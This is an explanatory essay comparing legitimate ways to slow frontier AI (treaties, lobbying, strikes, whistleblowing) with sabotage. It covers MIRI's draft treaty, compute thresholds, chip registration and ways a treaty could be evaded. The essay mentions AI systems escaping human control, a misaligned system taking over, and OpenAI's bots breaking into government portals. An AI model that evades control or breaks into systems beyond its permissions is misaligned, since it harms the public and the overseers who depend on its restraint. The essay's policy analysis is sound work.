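# Slowing risky AI development by legitimate means: treaties, lobbying, norms and whistleblowing compared with sabotage

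## What counts as a legitimate way to slow AI, and what counts as sabotage?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do this work. A new model first acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data, in a stage called pretraining. This is the slowest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. Laws and draft treaties set thresholds in training compute because a regulator can estimate it from chips and running time before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

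Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Some people want governments to ban it. A US bill of September 2026 would ban it permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Others want a pause, which would halt some AI development temporarily, unlike a ban, which has no planned end. Pauses can be short. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November 2026 that his company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

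### Why some people want slower development

The most common fear is loss of control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote on the same day as Amodei that even a perfectly aligned system (one that reliably does what people intend) might escape control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Many who share this fear worry about recursive self-improvement, which Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes as AI systems helping to build more capable successors, potentially with less human involvement.

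People can use an AI system to cause harm even when it stays under control. Amodei's proposed federal rules would have government agencies or licensed auditors test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, according to UA.News. AI can also cause harm without malicious users if institutions adapt too slowly. Unreleased Claude models recently helped develop an algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two major security standards, according to Business Standard. If such work ever breaks a standard, banks and governments will have to replace it, and they tend to do this slowly.

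Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that a delay could be useful even if it did not stop AI for good. One extra year is eight billion extra person-years, and only a tiny part of that has to go into useful safety or policy work for the delay to help. Relations between governments change in a year, and public opinion can change in a month, as it did in February 2020. She added that regulation and public distaste often hold a technology back by much more than a year or two.

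### Grace's essay and the problem of rivals

Grace's essay opened the debate among AI safety researchers, who had mostly avoided the subject of slowing down. She objected to a double standard in which people who would spend a decade trying to design a safe superintelligence dismissed persuading others not to build a dangerous one as hopelessly ambitious. Slowing AI became a much more common aim in that community around the time the essay appeared, though nobody can say how much of the change was due to her. She tentatively supported slowing AI in the near term, and was firmly in favor of thinking about it.

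By "slowing" she meant any of the following:

- less progress in AI overall, for instance because funding falls;
- a shift of effort from riskier work to other work;
- a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe, which could mean for ever if the systems are intrinsically unsafe.

The definition is broad, and it matters for the objections, several of which tell against the first meaning and hardly touch the second.

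One objection to slowing AI is that advanced systems might bring new medicines and longer lives, so a delay could shorten the lives of people alive today. Grace replied that narrower systems could deliver much of the medical progress, though she conceded that others disagree. On her view, shifting effort towards medical systems would do patients little harm, but a general collapse in funding would harm them much more.

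There was also a social objection. In an August 2022 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the AI world to a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). If safety researchers campaign against their friends at AI companies, they may lose both the friends and the influence. Grace thought it unfair to call such campaigning "defection", because many AI researchers share the worry (the median respondent in the survey she cites gave a 5–10% chance of human extinction) and nobody has a moral right to endanger the world without interference.

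The strongest objection to slowing down is that rivals may continue. In this race dynamic, each developer would accept a slower pace if all did, but fears losing ground by slowing alone. At a San Francisco protest in November 2026, Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, said that if only Anthropic slows, OpenAI gains the lead, and if only the United States slows, China does. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»* reports that he concluded only a treaty would work. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks such restraint could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

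Grace used a toy game to show that whether AI development is an arms race depends on how dangerous it is. Two players each choose whether to build. A player who builds gives up 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units if everyone survives, but both players lose 10 if there is a disaster. The payoffs to one player are as follows.

| What happens | No risk of disaster | 50% risk | Certain disaster |
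|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This player builds alone | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If building carries no risk of disaster, it is the better choice whatever the rival does, which is the classic arms race. If disaster is certain, building is never the better choice. At even odds of disaster, the best move is to copy the rival, so mutual restraint is stable if each side trusts the other to hold back.

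Using the same payoffs, let *p* be the chance of disaster if anyone builds. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is better than restraint only while *p* is below 45%. If a rival is already building, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* and abstaining is worth −10, so joining in is better until *p* reaches 90%. On these numbers, a researcher who believes the risk is 5–10% should race.

But Grace says she made the numbers up, and extinction is surely worse than losing ten units to a competitor. If extinction counts as a loss of 80 units, the lower threshold falls from 45% to 10%. The upper threshold stays at 90% however large the loss, because abstaining does nothing to prevent a disaster that the rival will risk anyway. The toy game is therefore a fairly good argument for agreements but a poor one for slowing down alone.

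Her more elaborate model weakens the second result. Each player splits effort between safety and capabilities, and some safety work helps the other side. In one example, the rival spends everything on capabilities, an unsafe system has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and a full commitment to safety cuts a player's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. The player should still put everything into safety, because half of that work carries over to the rival, and a rival who is halfway to safe is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. This result depends mostly on the carry-over, and the advice may well reverse if the rival ignores other people's safety research. Grace claims only that the answer is sensitive to such assumptions, and she is right.

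### Shah's objections

In a comment on a draft of the essay, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued that slowing AI might do harm even if it worked.

His first reason was what researchers call an overhang. Suppose a law caps the size of training runs for five years. Chips keep getting cheaper and algorithms more efficient, so when the cap ends, or somebody evades it, a developer can use the accumulated computing power in one large jump. It would then be easier for a misaligned system to take over, and society would have had less practice with the intermediate models. How much this counts against a slowdown depends on what the slowdown covers. A cap on training alone creates the largest overhang, while limits on chip production leave less hardware to accumulate, though algorithms still improve. Grace accepted the related point that developers who can delay only for a limited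 time might do better to delay later, when safety researchers can study more advanced systems.

Shah also expected restrictions to fall hardest on careful companies. A public campaign might produce compute limits for companies that say they are building artificial general intelligence, which tend to be the ones with safety teams. A firm that dismisses the idea and claims to sell powerful tools would carry on. Legislators could partly fix this by setting the threshold in FLOP, which does not depend on what a company calls its product, but that would still leave out foreign developers and anyone who gets the same ability from less compute. Voluntary restraint has no comparable fix, and the companies know it. Business Standard reports that OpenAI wants common industry standards so that firms that take longer over testing do not lose out. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where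 the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A third reason was personal. Shah had limited time and thought it better spent making AI systems safe than trying to prevent them. This supports a division of labour, so people with other skills can accept this reasoning and still lobby.

Together, the objections are strongest against slowing unilaterally and against badly drafted limits. They are much weaker against a limit that binds all the leading developers, though that is also the hardest kind to get.

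### Four tests for a legitimate route

Grace noticed that the phrase "slow down AI" made people think of industrial sabotage or terrorism, and she suspected this was one reason they dropped the subject so quickly. The methods she lists are more ordinary. People can decline to advance AI, persuade funders and hardware makers not to advance it, negotiate, shame, write precautions for laboratories to adopt, or regulate the trade in computing power.

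A legitimate route, then, is an open attempt to change AI development that works through persuasion, law or lawful refusal and leaves the final decision to others. Unilateral sabotage is covert or forcible damage to people, property or research by someone acting without public authority. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does the actor work in the open?
2. Is the act lawful, or does the actor at least accept the legal penalty?
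3. Does it avoid harm to people?
4. Does it leave the decision to others?

People can be open without publishing everything. Grace describes how Leo Szilárd and other physicists kept their nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s. They could submit a paper to a journal to get credit for a finding, and ask the editors to delay publication indefinitely. The physicists withheld their own results with the journal's knowledge, and did not damage anyone else's research.

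The fourth question leaves open which others should decide, and a company's board, a parliament and the whole of humanity would decide differently. Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the frontier companies and national governments. Someone who agrees with her may find a decision by Congress nearly as partial as one by OpenAI. Even so, a saboteur denies all of these bodies the chance to say no, which an open campaign would give them.

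An open letter passes all four tests. Its signatories give their names and its readers can ignore them.

A strike is usually legitimate too. Researchers who refuse to train a model withdraw only their own labour, and the employer can negotiate, replace them or drop the project. Whether the strike is legal is less certain, because the right to strike over a product's dangers, as opposed to pay or conditions, differs between countries. Even a very effective strike by a few irreplaceable people, which a critic might say comes close to a veto, is still a refusal to work, since an employer has no right to anyone's work beyond the contract.

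Blockades are harder to classify. People who sit down in front of an office or a data centre act openly and usually break the law. If they stay nonviolent and accept arrest, this is civil disobedience, public law-breaking meant to change law or policy, and it meets the second test in its weaker form. They avoid harm if they let emergency vehicles through. The dispute is over the last test. A blockade of a few hours is an appeal to the public and the company, but organisers who mean to stay until the site closes are trying to decide the matter themselves, even if they remain peaceful.

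People disagree about leaks of confidential documents for other reasons. The leaker often copies papers in secret and stays anonymous, and the law protects some disclosures and punishes others. Yet a leak can meet the fourth test better than anything else on the list, because regulators and voters cannot decide about a danger that a company hides from them. Whether a leak is legitimate depends mostly on what it contains. An insider who gives a regulator a suppressed safety report is a whistleblower in the ordinary sense, but one who posts a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, gives the technology to everyone and may speed up the development he fears.

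Secretly spoiling an employer's research is much less legitimate than a blockade under the tests, even though it involves no violence. An engineer who secretly corrupts results deceives colleagues, breaks the law or at least a contract, and makes a decision without the company or the public knowing. This could also harm people, since a company that trusts false results may release a system it would otherwise have held back. The engineer could instead refuse the task openly, resign, or report the danger.

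Arson fails every test. Even an arsonist who picks a building that seems empty at night can't control who is inside or who comes to put the fire out. Violence in this debate was hypothetical until the attacks of April 2026.

State force under a treaty fits neither definition. An agreement might let its members seize or destroy a data centre that trains a model above the agreed limit. Governments would have published the rule in advance and given the owner a chance to comply, so the act would be open. It would also be lawful against a country that signed, though its legality against a country that never signed is disputed. If it killed people, it would fail the third test. It would not be unilateral sabotage, because a public authority would carry it out under a rule that others could debate and reject, but that doesn't settle whether the force is morally better.

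The legitimate methods differ considerably in who must be persuaded and what makes a developer comply. Protest and whistleblowing don't bind anyone directly and work only through one of the other methods.

| Route | Who must be persuaded | What then binds developers | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Governments of the countries that can build frontier AI | Each country's own laws, with verification (checks that the others comply) | Global, if those countries join |
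| National legislation | Legislators and the head of government | Statute, regulators and courts | National, with some effect on foreign firms that sell there |
| State laws and local permits | State legislators, councils, planning officials | State law or permit conditions, unless preemption (a federal rule that overrides them) applies | Local |
| Protest | The public, then officials or executives | Nothing until a law or company decision follows | Local at first |
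| Professional norms | Researchers, journals and funders | Reputation, funding and access to publication | Potentially global |
| Company commitments | Executives, boards and investors | The company's own policy, which it can usually rewrite | One company, wherever it operates |
| Whistleblowing | A manager, a regulator or the public | Nothing until an investigation, law or company decision follows | One company at first |

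## How would a treaty limiting advanced AI work?

A treaty on advanced AI has to define the work that its members give up and let each member check that the others comply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has published a full draft of one. MIRI's staff think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely be a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles meant to delay superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems. The drafters call the numbers in the draft best guesses and admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

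The draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the draft forbids the steps that lead towards superintelligence. Members would presume that anyone who trained a model above the limits without permission was trying to build one.

### Who would run it

The United States and China would lead the coalition. The drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about everyone else, the next contender would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the drafters want almost every country to join. The main incentive to join is access to AI chips, which members could own and make under supervision but non-members would find very hard to buy.

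An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the technical rules. Its Director-General could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Other countries would have little say, because amendments take effect once the council agrees on them, whatever the remaining members think. Another version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a fifteen-seat council that mostly votes by majority. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Smaller states would probably prefer majority voting, but the United States or China could then lose a vote about its own data centres, and it's hard to see either of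 them agreeing to that.

### The limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

- Below 10²² operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must report the run in advance, let the technical body examine all their code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
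- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the technical body may grant for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.
- Further training of a model that predates the agreement may use at most 10²³ operations.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ training operations is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Developers have released the weights of many of the models above the ceiling, so no government could stop people from running them. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

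The drafters would rather have limited what a model can do, and they use training compute only as a stand-in.

### Why the treaty limits clusters as well as training runs

The same training run takes longer on fewer chips:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × utilisation)

The draft measures all hardware against one chip, Nvidia's H100, which does 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. It assumes that a developer would use 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed, and would reach 50% utilisation, meaning that the chips run at half their top speed in practice. Sixteen H100s would then do 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, operations per second. At that rate, they would reach 10²² operations in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ in two years. With 16-bit numbers, both times would double.

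Scher and colleagues give the times for other cluster sizes too, along with their view of how hard each size would be to find.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²² (monitored) | Time to 10²⁴ (banned above this) | Finding the cluster |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
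| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Challenging |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | No attempt to register |

The treaty would need to limit both training runs and unregistered clusters, because neither limit is enough alone. If it only capped training runs, someone with 100,000 unregistered chips could exceed the cap in an afternoon, before inspectors could arrive. A limit on unregistered clusters alone would let the owners of registered ones train whatever they liked. With both limits in place, a violator who stays below the cluster limit would need about two years to reach the training cap, and one who assembles a bigger cluster would run a greater risk of discovery.

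The draft therefore requires registration of any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s. Chips in different places count as one cluster if the links between them are fast enough, so an owner can't avoid registration by spreading such a cluster over several buildings.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold is well above what hobbyists own. MIRI's *Summary* compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The exact number is a compromise. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, August 2025) presented an earlier version with a threshold of eight chips, and the later text allows for a return to eight.

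### Registering the chips and watching their use

Each country would have 120 days to put its covered clusters into declared facilities and send the technical body a register of them, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it is and keep running existing models under supervision, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely.

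Inspectors would start with the biggest sites. The drafters aim to have every cluster above 10,000 H100s monitored on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few factories make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips used in AI hardware, and Scher guesses that about three factories do all of that work. The drafters concede that China has its own emerging supply chain. Under the draft, any factory the technical body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

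Inspectors would also need to know what registered chips are doing, especially whether they are training a model or running a finished one, which is called inference. They could use cameras, measure power consumption, or repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Slowing the connections between groups of chips would make large training runs very inefficient, because the groups must constantly exchange data, but would still allow inference, which needs very little exchange. Scher warned that this might fail if engineers get better at training over slow connections. Chips that can report on their own use, securely enough to withstand tampering by a government that owns them, are probably two to five years of development away, and any chip would have to stay off until inspectors can verify what it is doing.

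### The limits on research

Better algorithms would undermine these calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if sixteen chips needed two years to train a model at the start of the agreement, they could train an equally capable one in 81 days after two years, and in nine days after four.

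The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI;
- ways to spread training across unmonitored sites or otherwise evade the limits;
- advances in making AI chips;
- more powerful or efficient chip designs.

The technical body would permit some of this work under monitoring and ban the rest. Members could not fund, publish or teach the banned work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

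To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work in the restricted fields, track where they work now, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because there are few key people. They estimate the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they also count about a million employees at the main hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions of people with basic technical knowledge of AI.

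### Inspections, violations and withdrawal

A member that suspects a secret project could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Each country could face at most twenty such inspections a year. Insiders who report violations would get legal protection and an offer of asylum. The United States and China would also run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns.

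A serious weakness is that a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so as the text stands the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The council also needs consensus to decide whether a country has broken the agreement. National intelligence agencies partly make up for this, since neither government needs the other's permission to look at satellite images, but they can't go inside a building to inspect it.

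If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. A member could also act alone against anyone, inside or outside the agreement, if it had credible evidence of a forbidden attempt at superintelligence. It should first try sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless there was no time. As a last resort, the draft allows cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Any force would have to be necessary and proportionate, spare civilians where practical, and end once the threat was gone. The attacker would publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. The other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, and the council would review it afterwards.

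Leaving the treaty would be difficult. A member could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, but during that year it would have to send away its covered chips and its equipment for making advanced ones, or destroy them under supervision. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that wants to leave in order to race would have a strong incentive to ignore these duties, and the drafters acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work. They mention stronger options that they left out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

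### A simpler treaty and a weaker one

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a much shorter draft treaty with the same ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. Governments would regulate models above 10²¹ operations and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. They would report their own large concentrations of chips and later negotiate over an agency to verify the reports. The draft does not ban research, so governments could respond to better algorithms only by continuing to lower the thresholds.

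The treaty would come into force 60 days after a second country ratified it, even if neither country could build frontier AI. Members would report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council and settle disputes peacefully. The treaty does not authorise force, and a member could leave on six months' notice without surrendering any chips. It would be easier to sign than MIRI's draft, but also easier to cheat on.

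Miotti's treaty goes further in banning the possession and use of models above the ceiling, as well as their development. If governments adopted that wording now, they would outlaw dozens of existing models, including some that people have already downloaded. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by exempting existing models.

The early stages of MIRI's own suggested path amount to a weaker design, in which countries agree on red lines and share information but don't stop training. The United States and China would rule out certain uses of AI, such as being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and warn each other before very large training runs.

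Such promises are easy to make, and they might prevent one side from mistaking a jump in the other's AI for preparations to attack. They would do little to slow AI development, since both governments could keep every promise and still race each other to superintelligence. They would mostly help prepare for a slowdown, because officials would learn to exchange information and engineers could test verification methods. MIRI's publications differ somewhat on whether to start this way. The paper offers the staged path as one possibility, while the annotations on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website advise against smaller first steps, on the grounds that the danger may not become any clearer before it is too late.

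### Would the limits hold?

The thresholds are only as effective as the research ban. Under the drafters' plan, the technical body would test models from the monitored band and lower the limits if it saw progress. The limits can't keep falling forever, because smaller clusters are harder to find and the drafters think it would be wrong to monitor ordinary people's computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

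AI systems may also do the research themselves. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing models could not obviously contribute much towards superintelligence simply by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That judgement is now more than a year old. Scher said that once AI systems do most AI research, inspectors will have to check what finished models are working on, which is much harder than keeping track of a few thousand people. This is a good argument for an early treaty, since a late one would be harder to verify.

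Hidden chips are less of a threat than the table suggests. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in twelve days, and the drafters aren't sure that anyone would find it. But models already in use were trained with more computation than the limit allows, so a developer who only reached it would gain little. The same cluster would need more than three years to do 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit. A cluster of 10,000 would need about four months, though the drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find one that big. This margin will last only while algorithms remain about as efficient as they are now.

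Governments are the most likely to hide chips on that scale. Scher worried that the United States and China might each set some aside before inspectors arrived and assign some of their best scientists to a secret project. The drafters propose tracking chips before the agreement takes effect and checking sales records afterwards. They also rely on the fact that a large secret project needs many people, any of whom might report it. But they estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the initial inventory would be unreliable.

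Scher acknowledged that verifying the research ban was a weak point, and he described his list of methods as throwing everything at the problem and hoping that it works. He may be right that large projects would leak, but a handful of theorists with pens and whiteboards would be very hard to catch, and such a group could find a better algorithm.

The ban also restricts free inquiry. Scher acknowledged that the First Amendment generally forbids the US government to restrict speech in this way, but pointed out that US law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research too, but that AI progress would otherwise continue through algorithms, and that the ban can be narrow. It doesn't look especially narrow within computer science,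 because it extends to chip design and teaching, and the technical body can move the boundary later. The drafters acknowledge that the ban may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, as they suggest many experts do, could accept this restriction, but someone who puts it at 0.1% probably should not.

Inspection would also expose secrets. A company that wants to train in the monitored band has to show the technical body all its code and data, and the technical body has to pass what it learns to both Washington and Beijing. The draft includes some protections. Reviewers can work at the company's site, which logs their access, and they can't take data away. Military and intelligence data centres would get more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. These measures would help, but they conflict with the duty to share everything with two rival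 governments, and the text does not resolve this. Exposing commercial secrets would matter less than it does today, because a training method is worth less when nobody may use it on a large scale. Military secrets would keep their value, and the drafters accept that some sensitive information might leak.

Critics might add that a body which tracks chips and researchers would be useful to an authoritarian government. The drafters agree, but argue that the present course is worse because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world. This reply works only if such a system is near, since otherwise the surveillance would come first and the benefit might never arrive.

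### Force, with and without a treaty

Yudkowsky's 2023 *TIME* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, made a blunter case for enforcement. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters, cap the computing power used in training and lower the cap over time, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, states should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs. He was addressing governments and had in mind force used by states under an international agreement.

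Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. The disagreement is largely about probabilities. If we count only people now alive and assume that a nuclear war would kill half of them, a strike saves lives on average only when the reduction in extinction risk is more than half the risk of nuclear war it creates. A strike with a 4% chance of starting a nuclear war would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than two percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is the likely result of building superintelligence, so he would expect many strikes to meet this condition. But one data centre accounts for only part of the total risk, and a strike may only delay its owner.

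A strike on a small country without nuclear weapons carries little risk of nuclear war, but a strike on China or the United States carries a great deal. Those two countries have most of the world's frontier AI, so the threat of force is least believable where it matters most. MIRI's draft treaty would lower the danger somewhat, because members would know the rules in advance and would have promised not to retaliate, but countries that never joined would have made no such promise. MIRI appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies to armed attacks. Lawyers dispute how early a state may act to prevent one, and training a model is far from an armed attack in the usual sense.

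In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) described a form of deterrence without a treaty, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none would try. The possible responses escalate from espionage through covert sabotage to open attacks on data centres. The three thought that the great powers already deterred each other in something like this way.

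An advantage of this kind of deterrence is that nobody has to sign or ratify anything, but it also has no agreed limits. MIRI's draft sets a limit on the size of training runs, whereas under deterrence a government has to guess what its rivals will tolerate, and they have to guess what it is building. Without inspectors to confirm that a state's project is harmless, rivals may attack it by mistake. The threat also might not slow anyone down, because it punishes a state for pulling ahead. Two rivals that advance at the same speed could reach superintelligence together without either giving the other a reason to strike.

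## Have treaties restrained dangerous technologies, and how close is one on AI?

Governments have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) each ban a whole class of weapon, and the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each treaty did some good but was also seriously violated.

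| Treaty | Early warning | Opened for signature | In force | Years from warning to force | Main check on compliance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| NPT | 1945: the Franck Report, by scientists on the American bomb project, predicts an arms race | 1968 | 1970 | 25 | Inspectors audit nuclear material |
| BWC | 1925: the Geneva Protocol forbids the use of germ weapons in war | 1972 | 1975 | 50 | Complaints and voluntary reports only |
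| CWC | 1899: a declaration at The Hague forbids gas shells | 1993 | 1997 | 98 | Inspectors visit stockpiles and chemical plants |
| Montreal Protocol | 1974: Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland link CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, to ozone loss | 1987 | 1989 | 15 | Annual reports on production and trade, plus measurements of the air |

The intervals depend heavily on what counts as the first warning. For AI, the wait so far is 61 years if counted from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion", or three years if counted from the 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

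### What the four treaties achieved

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals. Every other member promises not to acquire one, and gets access to civil nuclear technology in return. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure each country's nuclear material, compare it with the official records, and install cameras and seals. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine had it in 2025. American security guarantees and sanctions account for some of that difference. South Africa is a clearer success for the treaty. It took apart its six bombs, joined in 1991 and let inspectors check that the bombs were gone.

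Iraq, a treaty member, ran a secret weapons programme that the agency missed until after the 1991 Gulf War, because inspectors mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. The agency then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but countries may decline it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The United States had already renounced germ weapons in 1969 and then destroyed its stockpile, which is probably the best-documented success. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the treaty. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments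 learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme. MIRI's draft agreement relies partly on leaks to expose large secret AI projects, but the Soviet case suggests that a closed state can keep a large project secret for well over a decade, or at least keep the details vague enough that nobody acts.

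Under the CWC, members declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit commercial plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities, much as AI treaties would use thresholds in training compute. In July 2023 the treaty's inspectorate confirmed that members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared. That total excludes any agent that members did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, yet the inspectorate's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in 2017.

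The CWC also allows a challenge inspection of any site in a member country. The treaty's council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours, so no single country has a veto. This power is far stronger than the version in MIRI's draft, which needs the consent of both Washington and Beijing. But in the CWC's first 25 years no member requested a challenge inspection, even about Syria. Governments may fear that they will be inspected in return, or that a search that finds nothing will clear a guilty country.

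The Montreal Protocol has the best record. It began with a plan to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and within three years its members agreed to phase them out completely. They restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and rich members paid for poorer ones to convert their factories. Production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state around 2040. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

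### Which of the helpful conditions does AI meet?

Visible harm helped with three of the treaties. Negotiators on chemical weapons had the examples of the First World War and, more recently, Halabja, a Kurdish town where Iraqi forces gassed thousands of people to death in 1988. Maps of the ozone hole alarmed people about a gas they couldn't see. Harm from AI has been less visible. OpenAI's bots broke into an Australian government portal and several US government sites in 2026, and similar reports followed about other laboratories, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* (2026). These break-ins worry officials, but they did far less harm than the attacks on Hiroshima or Halabja.

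Treaties also work better when few people can make the dangerous thing. Uranium enrichment requires large, unusual plants, and a small number of chemical companies made most CFCs. AI currently meets this condition because TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but this advantage may be shrinking. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese firms were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can legally buy, while they try to build their own supply. He thinks they are many years behind. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again on 16 November. Such restrictions slow China now but give it a reason to build factories that a later treaty would have to monitor.

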